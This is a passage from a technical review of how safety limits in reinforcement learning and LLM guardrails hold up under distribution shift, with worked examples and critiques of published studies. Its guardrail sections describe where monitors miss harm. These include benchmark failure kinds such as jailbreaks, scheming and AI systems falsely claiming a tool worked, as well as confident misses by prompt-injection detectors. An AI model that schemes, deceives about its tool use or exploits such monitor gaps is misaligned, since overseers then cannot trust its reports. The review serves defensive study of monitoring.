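$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

$R$ and $C$ are the reward and the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number at or slightly below 1; values below 1 give later events less weight. Both expectations depend on the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads to each new state. A heavier load or a smoother floor changes those probabilities, so a policy that stays within the limit in one building can exceed it in another.

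The limit also applies only to an average over many episodes (complete runs of the task). An average of 0.1 collisions per trip could mean one collision in every ten trips, or ten collisions in a single trip out of every hundred.

### How the penalty fits the training environment

A common way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the cost into a penalty on the reward. Training alternates between two steps. The agent first improves its policy for the combined score $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The training program then measures the average cost $\bar C_k$ over recent episodes and corrects the price:

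$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\bar C_k - d)\big)$$

If the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the agent becomes more careful, and if it is below, $\lambda$ falls and the agent takes more risks for reward. The step size $\eta$ is usually small. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) trained a simulated drone with a cost limit of 0.025, a starting multiplier $\lambda$ of 1 and a step size of 0.02. A measured cost of 0.125 would have raised the multiplier only to 1.002.

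Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for a fast trip, which causes 0.2 collisions on average, and 6 for a slow trip, which causes none. The limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per trip. Fast trips have the better combined score when $\lambda$ is below 20, and slow trips when it is above 20. Training therefore settles with $\lambda$ near 20 and the robot going fast on about half its trips, which puts its expected collisions at the limit.

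The company then moves the robot to a building with smoother floors, where a fast trip causes an average of 0.25 collisions and a slow one 0.08. The old policy still goes fast half the time, so it averages 0.165 collisions per trip, 65% over the limit. Retraining the policy with the old multiplier would make this worse. A fast trip would score 10 − 20 × 0.25 = 5 and a slow one 6 − 20 × 0.08 = 4.4, so the robot would always go fast and average 0.25 collisions per trip. To meet the limit again, the multiplier must rise to about 23.5 and the robot must go fast on only 12% of its trips.

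A cost limit therefore resembles a classifier's threshold. The designer permits a certain level of error, and tuning on one set of data uses up nearly all of it, leaving little margin if conditions change. But a company can move a threshold without changing the classifier, as it might after a model update. To change a cost limit, it has to train the agent again, because neither $d$ nor $\lambda$ affects the agent once training ends.

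An agent's errors can also lead to further errors, because each action determines the state it acts in next. One bad action can take it into situations it never met in training, whereas a guardrail that wrongly flags one prompt doesn't change the next user's prompt. The limits also differ, since a cost limit applies to the harm itself, while a threshold set from a false-alarm budget limits unnecessary interventions.

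### One virtual patient for training, nine for testing

People with diabetes respond differently to the same dose of insulin, so an agent that treats one patient safely may harm another. Kwon, Lamp and Feng studied this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), using 30 virtual patients split equally among children, adolescents and adults. Every five minutes, the agent could recommend insulin or a meal. It saw glucose readings and recent doses and meals, but not traits such as insulin sensitivity.

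The researchers simulated three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. For each condition and age group, they trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on patient 1 and tested the finished policies on patients 2 to 10. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

They judged the results by two clinical measures, requiring a time in range above 80% and an average risk index below 5. Time in range is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index gives more weight to extreme values. Its formula assigns a risk of zero to a reading near 112 mg/dL, about 8 to a reading at either edge of the range, and about 18 to a dangerously low reading of 54.

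| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
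| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms met both criteria on the training patients but neither on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. Five of the seven use the Lagrangian method, which adjusts a multiplier during training. CPO and CRPO enforce the limit in other ways and lost about as much, so the problem isn't limited to the Lagrangian method.

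PCPO is the exception because it never learned the task. It kept its training patients in range only 37% of the time, so its small improvement on new patients doesn't show that it generalises well.

The paper's appendix gives separate results for each condition, and these are slightly better than those in the main table, with time in range on new patients up to 3.7 points higher. By these figures, the seven algorithms still miss both criteria on average, but they meet both in 5 of 21 combinations of algorithm and condition.

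Kwon and colleagues used a single training patient per group, which makes overfitting likely. They did so because real patient data are scarce, and they argue that this forces the agent to learn general dynamics. The opposite seems more plausible, since training on only one patient doesn't show the agent how patients differ. Training on several patients might have closed much of the gap, but they didn't test this.

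Patient 1 in each group may also be unusually easy to treat, in which case any policy would do worse on the others. All seven algorithms trained on the same patients, so their agreement can't rule this out. Training on patient 2 and testing on patient 1 would help settle it.

The agents trained on one-day episodes and were tested on seven-day episodes, which give errors more time to build up. But according to the appendix, the scores for the training patients also come from seven-day episodes, so the extra days can't explain the difference between the two groups of patients.

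The study doesn't report how far the policies exceeded the cost limit they had trained under. That cost combines high, low and rapidly changing glucose, whereas the results for new patients use the clinical measures. A higher risk index suggests a higher cost.

### A shield that forecasts blood glucose

A shield checks an agent's proposed action during use and can replace or discourage it. The shield in the diabetes study takes the insulin doses most likely under the policy and forecasts the patient's glucose after each dose with every possible meal size. If any forecast value for a dose is below 80 mg/dL or above a similar upper threshold, the shield makes that dose less likely. The forecaster also adjusts to each patient's recent data, and the policy has no comparable way to do this.

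Low blood sugar begins at 70 mg/dL, so a threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 for forecasting errors. Below 60, the shield forces the patient to take sugar and blocks insulin regardless of the forecast. Between 60 and 80, it does not override the policy, because small errors in that range made the shield recommend sugar repeatedly.

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of margin. Let $G_\tau$ be the real glucose at time $\tau$ after an action, $\hat G_\tau$ the forecast, and $\varepsilon$ the margin. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-p$, the forecast never exceeds the real value by more than $\varepsilon$. If the shield permits the action, the lowest forecast is at least $70+\varepsilon$, so with the same probability

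$$\min_\tau G_\tau \;\ge\; \min_\tau \hat G_\tau - \varepsilon \;\ge\; 70$$

The proof is correct, but $p$ may be large. The researchers set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on held-out simulated data. In a separate test on unseen data, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL across nine patient groups and exceeded 10 in five of them. The guarantee requires the largest overestimate in the forecast period to stay within the margin, which can't happen very reliably in those five groups.

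The guarantee also covers only actions that the shield permits, and the shield makes other actions less likely but doesn't block them. At its weakest setting, it divides the odds of an unsafe action by about 150, so the agent will still sometimes take one.

Despite these gaps, the shield raised the number of combinations that met both criteria on new patients from 5 to 15, out of 21 from the seven competent algorithms. Time in range rose most in type 2 patients with a pump, by 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO.

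For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces sugar intake when glucose is below 70, and forces an insulin dose when glucose is above 250 unless enough insulin is already active. With this shield, none of the 21 combinations met both criteria. The table shows PPO-Lag's results on new type 1 patients.

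| Measure | No shield | Fixed rules | Forecasting shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Risk index | 5.49 | 9.35 | 3.90 |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented most of the low readings but caused many high ones. A forced correction can overshoot and trigger another in the opposite direction. Across eight algorithms and three conditions, the fixed rules raised the risk index in 23 of 24 cases. The exception was PCPO in type 2 patients without a pump, where the fixed rules also beat the forecasting shield. The forecasting shield mostly chooses among the actions PCPO proposes, and those are so poor that it can do little to reduce the risk.

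The forecasting shield also sometimes did harm. In type 2 patients without a pump, it made glucose swing more widely and high readings more common under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute the swings to rescue meals, which they consider worthwhile because the meals prevent dangerous lows. In the main results, type 1 patients under CUP and PCPO spent slightly less time in range with the shield than without it.

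Some of the gains are also uncertain. With the shield, RCPO's time in range in type 2 patients with a pump had a standard deviation of 18 points between training seeds. The largest gain without a pump, 11.8 points for CRPO, has a reported standard deviation of zero, which suggests it comes from a single run.

The main experiments assumed that patients always follow advice. In a further test, patients accepted only 75% or 50% of recommendations, and the shield still raised average time in range by 1.3 to 5.3 points, depending on the algorithm. These gains are slightly inflated because the researchers tried four strengths of the shield's penalty for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest time in range on the test. Picking a classifier's seed by its test score inflates results in the same way.

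### Setting a stricter limit in the simulator

If designers know roughly how inaccurate their simulator is, they can train with a stricter limit to compensate. Rabiei and colleagues prove a version of this for machines with an inner and an outer part, such as a drone whose tilt determines how it moves. They train the policy in a simplified model where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. The full drone needs time to tilt, and a separate controller makes it follow the commands as closely as it can.

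In the simplified model, every time step outside the safe region costs 1. If the expected total cost is at most $\delta$, the chance of ever leaving the region is also at most $\delta$, because any flight that leaves it costs at least 1. On the full drone, the policy then satisfies

$$P(\text{safe for the whole flight}) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\rho}$$

The last term is how much safety the transfer may lose. $L$ measures how strongly an error in tilt changes the drone's next movement, and $e_0$ is the initial tilt error. $D$ is the limit on how much the commanded tilt changes over the flight, $\beta$ is the error that each change adds, and $\rho$ is the share of the old error that remains after each step. A faster controller has a smaller $\rho$, so the transfer loses less safety.

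Suppose this term is 0.03 and the designer wants the full drone to stay safe on 95% of flights. Training with $\delta = 0.02$ guarantees this, while $\delta = 0.05$ would guarantee only 92%. If the term is larger than 0.05, no limit is strict enough, and the designer needs a better controller or a better model. The designer also has to recheck the term after training, because a policy with a stricter limit may change its commands more abruptly, which increases $D$.

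Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone whose goal lies on the edge of the safe region, so any overshoot counts as a failure. They varied the controller and flew the drone from 100 starting conditions with each setting. It left the safe region only with controllers that were both slow and prone to oscillate. The other controllers had no failures in 100 flights each, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

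The experiment supports the link between a good controller and safe transfer, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The paper doesn't give the bound's value for this drone. The training also limited the average cost per time step, which is a looser requirement than the theorem's limit on total cost.

### Training across many simulators

Robot designers often train a policy in many simulators at once, each with different friction, mass or other physical properties. This is called domain randomisation, and it avoids fitting the policy to one set of dynamics. But the safety constraint usually applies to the average across simulators, so a policy can meet it and still be unsafe in some of them. Suppose a delivery robot causes no collisions on half of the simulated floors and 0.2 per trip on the other half. It averages 0.1 collisions per trip, which meets a limit of 0.1. On a real floor like those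 in the second half, it would cause twice the permitted number.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a charge for uncertainty to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, v(s,a)$$

Here $v(s,a)$ measures how much the simulators disagree about what happens after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. A walking robot would receive an extra penalty for a movement that only some simulators predict will make it stumble. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where the simulators are unreliable, even if the average predicted cost is low.

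A proof by As and colleagues shows that the real cost stays within the limit if the penalty is at least as large as the possible effect of the simulators' errors. They also tested the method on two physical robot platforms, where the policies met their constraints without any training on the real machines. Ordinary domain randomisation often failed to meet the constraints in their experiments.

The method works best when the real environment is close to the range the simulators cover. Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error they all share. If every simulator leaves out the same flexible joint, for instance, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero.

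A shield can also estimate the new dynamics during use. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested this on navigation tasks in the style of Safety Gym, a standard set of simulations in which a small robot must avoid hazards. They varied gravity, mass, friction and other properties between 0.3 and 1.7 on the simulator's scale during training, then tested on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. The shield infers the current physics from the robot's recent movements, predicts the result of each candidate action, and adds a margin based on its recent errors.

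In these unfamiliar conditions, the shield combined with a safer training objective gave a better balance of reward and violations than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true physical values as inputs. Two of the six, CPO and Saute, also kept violations low but earned much less reward. The shield slowed the simulation by 5% to 45%, depending on the task.

The accompanying theorem limits the long-run violation rate to $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for moments when the shield has no safe action to choose. With $\delta$ at 2%, as in the experiments, and $\bar\epsilon$ at 5%, the limit is 6.9%. But the theorem doesn't bound $\bar\epsilon$ in a new environment, and if $\bar\epsilon$ is 1, the limit is 100%.

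### Learning in the new environment

An agent that keeps training in the new environment doesn't need its old policy to transfer perfectly. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) transferred only a model that estimates how many steps a robot is from the nearest unsafe state. They trained it on a Safety Gym task in which the robot presses buttons, then used it unchanged while a new policy learned to drive to a target. The new policy learned faster and got within its limit on safety violations sooner than a policy trained without the model.

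However, its final performance was lower than with a model trained on the target task from the start. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the hazards being in different places in the two tasks. When they let the transferred model keep learning, it reached similar final performance and still met the limit sooner. They tested the transfer in one direction between two fairly similar tasks, so these results may not extend to less similar ones.

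Some environments keep changing during use. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car joining a motorway while the traffic switched between different densities, speeds and levels of aggression. The method forecasts the size of the next change. If it is larger than the changes the agent recovered from safely in training, a shield permits less risk. This mainly reduced violations shortly after a change. However, the threshold depends on how well the agent recovered in training, so it too may not suit a new environment.

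Training in a new environment is itself dangerous, because the agent has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, reduce this danger with a cautious policy that takes over when necessary. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes its preferred action and then follows the cautious policy:

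$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes its preferred action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy. As the agent gathers data, its estimates become less pessimistic and it can take its preferred action more often.

Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies for five simulated tasks with the wrong dynamics, then continued the training with the correct ones. Their method stayed within the cost limit throughout on all five tasks, while the three rival methods sometimes exceeded it. They also tested the method on a small physical race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. In five training runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its original policy, and the average measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

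The safety proof for this method assumes that the cautious policy meets the constraint in the real environment. The results for diabetes patients suggest that an ordinary policy trained in a single simulator may not meet it, so designers need a more pessimistic way to train the cautious policy, such as the penalty for uncertainty in *SPiDR*. The two robot studies share several authors, who tested methods they had designed themselves, and cover only a handful of machines and tasks. The studies show that a constraint can still hold after the move from simulation to hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often it would.

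## Which methods keep a guardrail valid when conditions change?

No known method keeps a guardrail valid under every change. Statistical methods can hold the false-positive rate near its target if new benign prompts resemble the stored ones, or if the company knows how the mix of prompts has changed. Guardrails that also flag unfamiliar inputs, or pass doubtful ones to a reviewer, can catch more harm, but in tests they also flagged many harmless inputs. Choosing a design by its results on environments left out of training has rarely beaten ordinary validation.

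### Choosing a design on held-out environments

Leave-one-dataset-out testing seems a natural way for a company to compare versions of a guardrail, because the guardrail will receive prompts from new sources in use. Most research on which data to use for such comparisons concerns image classifiers. It calls each source of data a domain, such as photographs, sketches or the pictures from one camera.

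Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared nine training methods on seven image collections. They tried 20 settings for each method and picked the best in three ways. Ordinary validation tests each setting on held-back examples from the training domains and assumes the new domain will be similar. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn and tests the setting on it. This assumes the old and new domains come from one larger population of domains. An "oracle" picks the setting using labelled examples from the new domain, which designers rarely have.

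The table compares plain training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a model to use features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label, but how strongly and in which direction varies by domain.

| How the setting was chosen | Plain training, all seven collections | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
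|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM appears to offer no benefit under ordinary validation, but it wins by almost 12 points under oracle validation. Colour still works as a shortcut in the training domains, so validation there favours settings that exploit it. The choice of validation data therefore determined which method won. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

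Leave-one-domain-out validation did 3.2 points worse than ordinary validation, but most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. The average difference on the other six collections is 0.8 points.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a more careful rule. It takes the 16 of 64 settings that do best in ordinary validation, then picks the one with the highest average score on left-out domains, after subtracting a penalty for uneven results. Zaveri developed the rule on two image collections, then applied it unchanged to 14 new domains from two others. Compared with ordinary validation, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better in five domains and worse in nine.

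In all 14 cases, the chosen setting scored better on the left-out training domains, as the rule is designed to ensure, but it seldom scored better on the new domain. In 11 of the 14 cases, the winning setting changed with the random seed. The interval does not rule out a small benefit. The study used one small image model with short training runs, so a guardrail might behave differently.

Leaving datasets out is still a good way to measure a guardrail, since it exposed gaps of 8 to 17 points in Fomin's probes, but the evidence that it also helps in choosing better designs is weak. Goehausen and Sousa use datasets for a simpler check on the threshold. They find the threshold that would give the target FPR on each dataset and compare it with the single threshold they release. If the thresholds are far apart, the released one will probably miss the target FPR on some new sources.

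### Conformal risk control and its weak point

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps an average error below a limit, without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the general rule. For false alarms, it takes the lowest threshold $T$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k(T) + 1}{m + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $m$ is the number of benign calibration prompts, $k(T)$ is how many of them score above $T$, and $\alpha$ is the budget. The added 1 treats the next prompt as if the guardrail were certain to flag it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, this gives the tenth-highest score, the natural threshold from order statistics. It has the same drawback, since it keeps the FPR within budget only on average over calibration sets.

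The method can also limit other errors, such as the average share of harmful passages that a guardrail misses in a document. The error must have a known maximum and must never rise as the threshold moves in the safer direction. F1 can rise and then fall as the threshold moves, so the method's guarantee does not cover a threshold tuned for F1.

The proof assumes only that the calibration prompts and the next prompt are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If 1,001 prompts are exchangeable, the newest is as likely as any other to be among the ten highest-scoring, a chance of 10 in 1,001. The proof fails when new prompts come from a source that tends to score higher. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged up to 30% of those from real users. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lists the exchangeability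 assumption as a limitation of the standard method.

### Weighting for a known change in the mix

If the company knows how its traffic has changed, it can correct for the change. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's benign prompts are of type A, of which the guardrail flags 0.5%, and 10% are of type B, of which it flags 5.5%. Overall it flags

$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 5.5\% = 1\%$$

If the mix becomes half and half, the guardrail flags 3% of benign prompts, although it treats each type exactly as before.

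The company can estimate the new rate from 1,000 stored prompts by weighting each one by the new share of its type divided by the old share. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for type A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for type B. The weighted share of flagged prompts estimates the new rate of 3%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses such weights to restore conformal guarantees, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extend them to risk control.

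The correction makes the estimate less precise. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

By this rule, the 1,000 stored prompts give about as much precision as 360 fresh ones from the new mix. That estimate is too high here because most false alarms now come from type B, and only 100 of the stored prompts are of that type. When calculated directly, the sampling error matches that of about 220 fresh prompts.

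Setting a new threshold is harder still. The weights add up to 1,000, so a 1% budget allows prompts with a total weight of about 10 to score above the threshold. Two type B prompts reach that limit, so the new threshold depends on the two or three highest scores among 100 prompts. A company that expects type B prompts to become more common should store more of them in advance.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that some loss of precision is unavoidable. The error for a given calibration set includes a term that grows with the chi-squared distance between the old and new mix. This distance measures how unequal the weights are. In the example it is 1.78, and 1,000 / (1 + 1.78) is again about 360.

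Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more precise, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that it generally introduces bias. With type B's weight capped at 2.5, the effective sample size rises to about 620, but the estimated false positive rate falls to 2.2%, below the true rate of 3%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise. They built prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, then changed the mix of test cases. Coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting restored it to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between trials. They had created the change themselves, so they could use the exact weights.

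A company would have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell stored prompts from current ones. The method also assumes that the guardrail's error rate on each type of prompt stays the same, and that the store contains every type. If the classifier can separate stored from current prompts almost perfectly, very few stored prompts resemble the current ones and the weights become extreme. Fomin's classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from at least about 90% of the time, so weighting probably can't correct for a move from one benchmark to another.

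When the company doesn't know the new mix, it can only use a general bound. A change that moves 40% of traffic from type A to type B can raise the probability of any event by at most 40 percentage points, so a 1% guarantee becomes 41%. The bound for arbitrary shifts in *Conformal Risk Control* is looser because it adds up the distance for every calibration case, and with 1,000 cases it would exceed 100%. Collecting a few hundred fresh benign prompts would be far more useful than either bound.

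### Two methods for monitors in use

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer and colleagues apply conformal risk control to text as a model writes it. A second model scores the text at every step. The designer can limit the share of safe texts that trigger an alarm. This limit holds on average or, with a stricter threshold, with a stated probability. Both guarantees assume exchangeable data.

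The researchers tested the monitor on solutions to mathematics problems, single harmful exchanges (the FineHarm dataset) and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the limits on all three, but detection depended on the scoring model. A model trained for FineHarm caught nearly all the harmful text in that dataset, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose guardrail, caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. On mathematics, with a false-alarm limit near 30%, a dedicated scoring model caught over 90% of wrong solutions. Scoring by the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions caught about half.

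The designer can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. This worked as intended on the mathematics problems, but low limits on misses led to many false alarms. These experiments support the method when calibration and test cases come from the same dataset, but they don't test it after a shift.

Berlin proposes a fixed score scale to handle a different change, the release of a new detector. An application can keep separate thresholds on this scale for logging, alerts and blocking. The method only estimates the false positive rate at each threshold, without a formal guarantee.

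In the card fraud test, Berlin fitted the scale on about 60,000 genuine transactions and checked it on 139,000 others. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of genuine transactions flagged 0.1005% of those others. One meant to flag 0.01% flagged 0.0093%, but that was only 13 transactions, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin also writes that 24 of the transactions used for fitting share the highest score, so any threshold would flag either none of them or at least 0.04%. This contradicts the paper's report that the 0.01% threshold flagged 0.0100% of the same transactions.

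The test did not include a change of release, and Berlin acknowledges that the method relies on stable benign traffic. In the example with two types of prompt, a score meant to correspond to a 1% FPR would correspond to 3% after the mix changed.

### Adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs

A company can't calibrate a guardrail for a kind of harm nobody has seen, but it can try to flag whatever looks unlike the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MOOD to test this idea in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Released guardrails have been trained on most known kinds of harm, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left several kinds out. They then tested these guardrails on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure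 code and false claims that a software tool had worked.

They tried two main measures of unfamiliarity. Perplexity is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text improbable. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the centre of those for safe training conversations, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. The combined score is

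$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)$$

The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar harm and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. To test for false alarms, they translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The table gives results for guardrails built on the Gemma 2 9B model.

| Guardrail | TPR, familiar harm | TPR, average of seven new failures | FPR, safe Swahili |
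|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 90.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes the familiar harm. On the seven new failures alone, it rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Over two fifths of that gain comes from jailbreaks, where detection rose from 46% to 70%. The guardrail with both detectors caught less than 3% for insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools. Every use of a tool in the training data was safe, so the guard model had apparently learned to treat tool use as a sign of safety.

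Adding a detector can improve detection with less compute than using a larger guard model. With the Qwen2.5 models, a guard of 1.5 billion parameters combined with a detector matched or beat a guard of 32 billion without one. Training on more kinds of failure was less reliable. Training on six of the seven kinds and testing on the seventh showed a clear benefit for hidden tool use and scheming, but little difference for most of the others.

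The false alarms are a serious problem, because a company that opened its chatbot to Swahili speakers would block nearly all of their harmless conversations. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector, the false positive rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6% and detection of harm stayed the same. This fix needs little data, but 7.6% is still far above the 1% target, and the company would have to notice each new kind of benign traffic and repeat the fix. Swahili was also the only unfamiliar benign traffic tested, so the usual false positive rate on such traffic is unknown.

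### Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer

A guardrail can also decide only the clear cases and defer the others to a slower, more capable reviewer. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, tested this on prompt injections. It used three fast detectors, one at a time, as the first stage: two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model trained to give reliable probabilities. GPT-5.5 reviewed the deferred inputs.

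The researchers used separate development and calibration data to choose the prompts, probability corrections and reviewer's threshold, and froze these before running 47,611 test cases. They then sent the reviewer more and more inputs, starting with those on which the first stage was least certain, until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks.

| First stage | Inputs sent for review | Benign inputs flagged by the whole system |
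|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 92.5% | 43.7% |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% |

Deferral therefore saved fewer than one review in ten, probably because the first stage was confident about many of its mistakes. At its default threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of attacks and gave those it missed an average attack probability of only 1%. Such attacks don't look uncertain, so they reach the reviewer late. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, made the probabilities less extreme but didn't change their order, so it saved no reviews.

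The reviewer caused many of the false alarms because the researchers, to avoid misses, had set its threshold so low that it flagged 98.6% of benign calibration inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 13% of benign test inputs but missed 17% of attacks, so sending it every input would still not have met the 1% target. Each review also took about four seconds on average, compared with less than a twentieth of a second for Prompt Guard 2.

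The exact review rates apply only to this test, in which 88% of the inputs are attacks. They may be slightly optimistic, because Lan and colleagues found the points in the table using the test labels. The share of benign inputs flagged depends on the kind of benign input, not on how common attacks are. Nearly all the benign inputs in this test came from *PIDS-Bench*, which includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Deferral could work much better with a more accurate reviewer or a looser limit on misses.

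### The methods compared

Some remedies apply only to particular guardrails. Examples include varying the written policy during training, and using shields and stricter cost limits in reinforcement learning. The table covers the more general methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on held-out environments | New environments differ from the old ones much as the old ones differ from each other | Several labelled environments | Better held-out scores often don't carry over |
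| Conformal risk control | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Labelled cases from the current source | Error rates miss their limits when the source changes |
| Weighting | Only the mix of inputs changes, by a known amount | Stored cases of every type, and the new mix | Too few stored cases of a type that becomes common |
| Recalibration at each release | Benign traffic stays the same | Many benign cases to score again | Users' benign prompts change |
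| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | New harm looks unfamiliar and most benign inputs don't | Safe examples, including new kinds as they appear | False alarms on new kinds of benign input |
| Deferral to a reviewer | The first stage is uncertain when it is wrong, and the reviewer is accurate | Calibration cases for both stages, and a budget for reviews | Confident misses, or a reviewer that flags too much |
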